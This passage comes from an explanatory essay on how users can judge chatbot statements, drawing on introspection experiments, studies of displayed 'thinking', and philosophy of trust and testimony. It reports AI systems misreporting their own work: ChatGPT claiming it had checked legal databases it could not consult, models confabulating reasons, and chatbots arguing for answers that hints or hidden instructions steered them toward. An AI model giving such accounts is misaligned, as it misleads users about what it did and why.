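Another experiment in that study is closer to asking a chatbot for its reasons. Lindsey put an unrelated word into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. But when he also inserted the matching concept into its internal activity from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state and not only on the text. The experiment also shows how such a report can be wrong, because Lindsey had planted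 the intention the model claimed.

Even if a model can sometimes detect some of its states, it can't reliably explain why it blamed the water heater. The user can't tell from the wording whether a particular explanation is accurate.

### The effect of visible thinking

Users respond to displayed thinking whether or not it had anything to do with the answer. In *Watching AI Think*, 234 people each told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Before the chatbot replied, two of the three groups saw five seconds of displayed "thinking" that promised either empathy or expert guidance.

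The researchers produced this text by telling GPT-4o to describe the chatbot's values and intentions. They generated the advice with a separate prompt, which was the same for all three groups, so the displayed thinking wasn't a record of how the model produced the advice.

The displayed thinking still changed people's impressions. People who saw the promises of expertise rated the chatbot 72 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 62 among those who saw no thinking. The promises of empathy raised warmth ratings from 4.0 to 4.7 out of 7 and made the chatbot seem more empathetic. Competence ratings didn't differ significantly. One person in the expertise group felt reassured that the information came from sources the chatbot considered reliable, although the chatbot had only claimed to draw on such knowledge. Some people in the empathy group found the display fake or patronising.

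The five-second pause may have contributed to these effects, because only the groups with visible thinking had it, and several people took it as a sign that the chatbot was considering their problem carefully. The text must have mattered too, since the two kinds of thinking had different effects. The experiment didn't test what happens when the advice is wrong, or when users see the longer working that some chatbots display for a calculation. But it shows that a company can make its chatbot seem more trustworthy by adding a description of good intentions, without improving the advice.

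### Good reasons that came afterwards

People also give reasons that didn't produce their choices. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and almost all denied that position could have affected it. We would say they were mistaken about their reasons rather than dishonest.

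A reason found after reaching a conclusion can still support it. A mathematician may guess a theorem years before finding a proof, and the proof is still valid. If the chatbot first says "the fridge can't explain it all" because the problem fits a familiar pattern, and then shows that 36 kWh is 18% of 200 kWh, the calculation supports the claim as well as if it had come first.

Whether such a justification is honest depends on what the chatbot presents it as. "The fridge explains only 18% of the rise, because it uses 36 of the 200 kWh" is a claim about the bill, and it can be true however the model reached it. If the chatbot says "I worked this out by comparing your appliances one by one", it is describing its own reasoning, and the description is false if no such comparison took place. It may still be an error rather than a lie if the model can't detect how it reached the answer, like the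 shoppers' remarks about quality. Designers have less of an excuse if they label a panel "thinking" when they know its text played no part in the answer.

A sound justification can also mislead by leaving out what influenced the choice. If the supplier's chatbot recommends the night tariff because of its instructions and then supports it with correct figures, the user will think the recommendation was based on those figures. But the chatbot would have found figures in favour of the supplier's tariff in any case.

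This omission matters less the more fully she can check the argument. If she can verify every step of a calculation, she can accept the result without knowing what led the chatbot to it. A diagnosis is different because it depends on which causes the chatbot considered and which it left out, and its stated reasons may not show this. In the hint experiments, models often wrote plausible arguments for whichever answer the hint suggested, even when it was wrong. If a chatbot could have argued equally well for the fridge, its argument for the heater gives her little reason to prefer the heater until she checks the facts it relies on.

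## Trust, and how to read what a chatbot says

A user who checked every statement a chatbot made would save little time by using it, so users have to accept some statements unchecked. People often call this trusting the chatbot. Philosophers usually mean more by trust, and the difference affects what a user can expect when a statement turns out to be false.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier described trust as reliance on another person's good will. People can rely on someone's habits, fears or love of money without trusting him. Kant kept such regular hours that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting only on his habits. Someone who trusts, by contrast, "can be betrayed, or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and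 Loyalty* points out that most later writers discuss betrayal and ignore being let down. A friend who promises to read the user's meter and forgets has let her down, though "betrayal" would be too strong.

Baier noted that people often trust and rely on someone at the same time. Customers who learn that someone has poisoned food in a shop may still have to shop there. They can rely on the shopkeeper to take precautions because he wants to protect his profits, and they may also trust him to want them unharmed. A chatbot's user can likewise rely on the company's wish to keep her as a customer, but this protects her only while keeping her as a customer also serves her interests.

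Good will may not be what defines trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, critics object that people trust strangers without assuming any good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Some philosophers therefore add that the person who trusts must think the other owes her something. In that sense, a user trusts a chatbot only if she expects it to be accountable to her for what it says, and there is little reason to think today's chatbots can be.

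The encyclopedia also notes that, past some point, the more closely people monitor someone, the less they trust him. Advising a user to check a chatbot's statements therefore means advising her not to trust it fully. With people, there can be good reasons not to check. Checking can be disrespectful, and trust sometimes makes people more trustworthy, as when parents lend a teenager the car in the hope that he will become more responsible. Neither reason applies well to chatbots, because a chatbot does not become more accurate when a user stops checking it, and checking does not wrong it if it has no interests.

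### Informants and sources of information

The philosopher Edward Craig distinguishes informants from mere sources of information. A plumber who tells the user that her thermostat has failed is an informant. If a neighbour sees the plumber's van outside and infers that something has broken, the plumber is only a source of information for the neighbour.

MacBain (2004) explains that Craig starts from what the concept of knowledge does for people, instead of looking for necessary and sufficient conditions, and that the good informant is central to his account. Craig argues that someone who lacks the relevant belief does not know, and is at most a potential source of information. If chatbots have no beliefs, the same is true of them.

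But informants, unlike ordinary sources, can also see why someone is asking and offer useful information that the person did not request. A thermometer shows only the temperature, even when a window is open, but a chatbot may ask for the dates on both bills when the user has asked only about her fridge. It therefore has one of an informant's most useful abilities even if it believes nothing, which may be why people find it hard to think of it as an instrument.

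### Three ways to read a false price

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that her supplier's night tariff is €0.22 per kilowatt-hour when it is actually €0.26. The consequences of the mistake depend on whether she treats the statement as testimony, an instrument reading, or a suggestion.

In Interaksyon's *ChatGPT can’t lie to you, but you still shouldn’t trust it* (2023), the philosopher Mackenzie Graham describes the assurance theory of testimony. A person who tells someone that it is raining takes responsibility for the truth of the claim, which gives the listener a reason to believe it. If the speaker was only guessing, he has let the listener down even if it is raining, because he vouched for something he didn't know. Sparrow et al. similarly hold that giving testimony requires standing behind one's words. On these views, the false price is failed testimony only if someone, such as the supplier,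 stood behind it.

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, proposes a separate category for chatbots. Someone gains knowledge through AI-testimony when four conditions hold:

- The output states a claim, or lets her infer one.
- An AI system generated the output, and no other person was directly involved in delivering it.
- She perceives it much as she would perceive testimony from a person.
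- The claim is true.

Freiman agrees that chatbots have no intentions and can't be objects of trust, so he directs questions about trust and responsibility, including those of the user with the false price, to the people and institutions behind them. He leaves open how to divide responsibility when many people have contributed to a system. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on how to treat AI systems as testifiers, calls this kind of approach the Revisionary Stance because it changes existing concepts or invents new ones to suit AI.

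Users cannot decide whether to believe an output by checking whether it is AI-testimony in Freiman's sense. A defibrillator's recorded instruction to attach its pads is not AI-testimony, because no AI generated it, but anyone using the device should follow it. An assistant that takes vaccination figures from a World Health Organization database and a language model that answers without consulting any source can both give AI-testimony. The conditions about production and perception do not distinguish between them, though the assistant's answer has much better support. A more human voice would also bring a chatbot's output closer to testimony without making it more likely to be true.

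Graham himself prefers to treat a chatbot as an instrument that people may sometimes rely on but shouldn't trust. If a friend carelessly let Graham's prizewinning tulips die, Graham might rightly feel betrayed, but if an automatic sprinkler failed, he could only be disappointed. He calls ChatGPT at best a "truth-ometer", and in 2023 he did not think it was very accurate. His article opens with a sentence about ChatGPT that ChatGPT wrote. At the end, he tells readers that they should not have trusted that sentence, then gives them his own assurance that it is true.

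On this reading, the false price is like a faulty measurement, and the user should rely less on the chatbot for prices. Jülich's paper on machine assertion cites Saxena (2026) as another recent defender of the instrument view. Ernest Sosa argued in 2006 that people justify their reliance on an instrument by experience, since each correct reading is a reason to trust the next. This justification works well for a thermometer, which measures one thing in one way. But Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that an overall accuracy figure would be of little use to a chatbot's user. Accuracy varies with the topic, so a long record of correct sums is no evidence of how well the chatbot reports tariffs. It also varies with the wording of the question, and the company may change the system between two conversations.

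Magnus's argument supports the most cautious reading, on which the price is a suggestion with no authority until the user checks it. If the price is wrong, the suggestion has failed, and a user who relied on it without checking made a mistake. Magnus is willing to believe an online shop's notice that a product is out of stock. He asks whether he could believe a chatbot even to that extent, and finds that the usual ways of judging a source don't help. A chatbot is not an established authority, and he can't judge it by its style, as he might judge an article on high-energy physics by whether the writer sounds like a physicist. People who learn to talk like physicists usually learn some physics on the way, but a chatbot can produce expert-sounding prose whether or not the content is right.

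His argument about style still holds for current chatbots, because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. His claim that a chatbot has a model only of discourse, not of the world, is less well supported. He discusses a language model that learned to represent the state of an Othello board from records of games, but replies that a chatbot's training mixes such records with everything else people write. He also says that finding real citations requires ordinary database searches. Chatbots with search tools can now run these, though they can still misreport the results.

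Others defend the idea of trusting machines. Ramón Alvarado describes accepting an AI system's claims as epistemic trust. Mark Coeckelbergh, whom Freiman quotes, takes trust in an artefact to be indirect trust in the people connected with it. Magnus reports C. Thi Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude, "a disposition against deliberating", which people can take towards objects. Magnus replies that this attitude is out of place with chatbots, because beliefs from them should rest on reflection. A user who has stopped questioning prices would also be slow to notice the false price. An unquestioning attitude does suit a pocket calculator, which has a long record on one kind of task and doesn't change overnight.

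The three readings are compatible because they suit different statements. If the supplier's own chatbot states the current tariff and the supplier stands by it, the user can treat the statement as the supplier's testimony. She can treat a well-tested chatbot's arithmetic much like a calculator's. But when a general-purpose chatbot diagnoses a water heater it has no readings from, the diagnosis is a suggestion until she checks it.

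### What users check

Surveys suggest that many people sometimes accept AI output without checking it. In a study that the University of Melbourne and KPMG published in 2025, 66% of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. The figure doesn't show how often they did so, or whether the tasks were important.

Browsing records also suggest that people rarely open the sources. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked a link in it in about 1% of visits. These were search pages rather than conversations, and many of the questions may not have been worth checking. Jülich cites a 2026 experiment by Knor and colleagues on political searches, in which showing people sources or similar cues did not significantly increase how often they decided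 to check an answer.

How closely people check a chatbot's output seems to depend more on what they know and what is at stake. In 2025, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Participants said they scrutinised output to improve their work or avoid harmful mistakes, and that lack of time and unfamiliar subjects made this harder. These are self-reports, and the link with confidence doesn't show which caused which. But if unfamiliarity discourages checking, people will check less on subjects where they are also less able to notice errors.

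It is less clear what people expect of a chatbot's claims. The University of Zurich project *Norms of Assertion in Linguistic Human-AI Interaction* (2025–2028) is investigating these expectations, how people respond when a chatbot fails to meet them, and whether the answers differ between languages and cultures.

The fact that a reply seems to make sense is also weak evidence that it is right. In an experiment that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel described in 1967, ten students discussed a personal problem with someone they believed was a trainee counsellor, who could answer only yes or no. The answers had been set in advance using a table of random numbers. The students generally heard them as advice and found reasons for them. When the answers contradicted one another, some students became suspicious, and while they were suspicious they stopped treating the replies as answers and were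 unwilling to continue.

Suspicion about who is speaking can mislead people as well. In 2018, Google introduced Duplex, a system that telephoned businesses to make bookings in a human-sounding voice. People who listened to a recording of one restaurant booking took the caller's directness and a 1.5-second pause as signs of a machine. Journalists later established that the caller was human. The booking had gone smoothly, and the listeners would probably not have noticed the pause if they hadn't known about Duplex.

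Telemarketers made the opposite mistake with Lenny, a program that plays recorded phrases in an old man's voice to waste their time. Merve Sahin and colleagues examined 200 of its calls in 2017. The calls lasted ten minutes on average, and the caller explicitly mentioned talking to a machine in only 5% of them. Many callers put the odd replies down to poor hearing or old age. Those who realised what Lenny was could no longer make sense of the conversation as a sales call, and some began testing the program.

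In each case, what people believed about the speaker affected how they interpreted the words. If a chatbot identifies itself as one, the user doesn't have to guess whether she is talking to a person or a machine, and real people aren't mistaken for machines. She can then focus on whether a statement is right, which she can't judge from a human-sounding voice or an odd pause.

### When rejecting an answer helps

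A more suspicious user isn't necessarily more accurate. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 85 right. Ana and Ben each accept some of the answers and replace the rest with their own.

| | Accepting everything | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 85 | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 9 | 3 |
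| Own answers that are right | 0 | 9 of 14 | 10 of 18 |
| Right answers in the end | 85 | 89 | 80 |

Ana does better than someone who accepts everything, and Ben does worse. The difference from accepting everything is

own answers that are right − right answers rejected.

For Ana this is 9 − 5 = 4, and for Ben it is 10 − 15 = −5. Replacing answers therefore helps only if the user is right more often than the chatbot on the questions where they reject its answer. Ana is right on 64% of those questions and the chatbot on 36%. Ben is right on 56% of his, but the chatbot is right on 83%.

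Ben's own answers are only a little worse than Ana's. His main problem is that he is bad at choosing which of the chatbot's answers to reject. The chatbot is right on 85% of all the questions and on 83% of those where he rejects its answer, so he would have done almost as well by picking at random which ones to reject. Ana can tell, though imperfectly, when the chatbot is wrong.

Doubt is more useful when it leads to a check instead of a guess. If Ana and Ben had each looked up the answers they doubted in a reliable source, Ana would have ended with 94 right answers. Ben would have ended with 88, still above 85 even though his doubts were poorly aimed.

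The value of a check depends on what a mistake would cost. If 15% of diagnoses like this one are wrong, and acting on a wrong one costs the user €90, a check that always catches the error saves her 0.15 × €90 = €13.50 on average, so she should be willing to spend a few minutes reading the meter. If she is only curious about how much a fridge uses, even a quick check may not be worth it.

She needs better signs than fluency to choose what to check. An answer is worth checking if it conflicts with a figure on her bill, depends on something the chatbot couldn't have known, or changes when she asks again. The chatbot's stated confidence also helps if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

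### Reading each kind of contribution

In a conversation about a problem, a chatbot makes several kinds of statements, and they need different checks. For each one, the user can ask what supports it besides the chatbot having said it.

A calculation depends on its inputs and steps, which she can check if the chatbot shows them. The arithmetic may be wrong, or it may be correct but use the wrong price or compare two bills that cover different periods. She can redo the arithmetic with a calculator and compare the inputs with her bill. A rough estimate catches the worst mistakes. A 2 kW heater that runs for three hours a day uses 180 kWh in 30 days, which costs €54 at €0.30 per kWh. If the chatbot gave 1,800 kWh instead, the heater alone would cost €540, far more than her €140 bill.

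When a chatbot gives a fact with a source, the source has to support it. The source may not exist, may be out of date, or may not contain the fact. Jülich stresses that a source may also be genuine and relevant but too weak for the conclusion. A supplier's page might confirm that a night tariff costs €0.22 without showing that it would save the user money, since she may use most of her electricity during the day. She should open the page, find the passage, and check the date and whether the tariff is available at her address.

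A hypothesis can fit the facts and still be wrong, because another cause may fit them equally well. To test the hypothesis that a heater runs all night, the user needs an observation that would come out differently if it were false. She can read the meter at 11 p.m. and again at 7 a.m. A 2 kW heater running for those eight hours would use 16 kWh, so if the readings differ by only 2 kWh, the heater did not run all that night. If they differ by 18 kWh, it may have, but she would have to repeat the test with the heater switched off to find out whether something else was using the power.

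She can judge an objection on its merits, whoever makes it. The objection that a fridge using 36 kWh can't account for 200 kWh is good if both figures are right, even if the chatbot making it is unreliable and has no view of its own. Objections fail when they rest on a false premise, miss the point, or attack something she didn't claim. She can restate the premises and ask whether her claim could still be true if those premises were true. Some premises also need checking. If the objection depends on how much electricity her model of fridge uses, she should look at the energy label.

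A user can't judge a report such as "I checked your supplier's website" on its merits, because the words would be the same if no search had taken place. Only a record of the search can support it. Without one, she should treat the claim as unchecked, though she may be able to confirm the result elsewhere. Asking the chatbot again is not a check, because the answer comes from the same source. Magnus describes two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, though it had no means of consulting any.

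How to check a chatbot's statement about itself depends on what the statement concerns. "I don't keep your messages" is a claim about a product, which she can check against the company's documentation and settings. Checking "I'm 80% sure" requires a record of how often such claims have proved right. If the chatbot says it blamed the heater because of the meter readings, its explanation may not match what produced the answer. To test this, she can start several new conversations with the same readings but leave out her remark that the heater is old. If the chatbot then usually names another cause, her remark probably influenced the original answer. If it still names the heater, her remark is less likely to have decided the answer, though this doesn't prove the chatbot's explanation.

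A single reply can combine several of these. Suppose the chatbot says, "I checked your supplier's website. The price rose to €0.525 this month. At that price, last month's 267 kWh would cost €140, so the heater isn't to blame." The first sentence reports an action, the second states a fact, and the third gives a calculation and a conclusion. The calculation is correct, but the conclusion assumes that she used the same amount of electricity in both months. She can check the price and that assumption against the price and kilowatt-hours on her new bill. If the bill shows €0.525 and 267 kWh, the higher price explains the rise, whether or not the chatbot opened the website.
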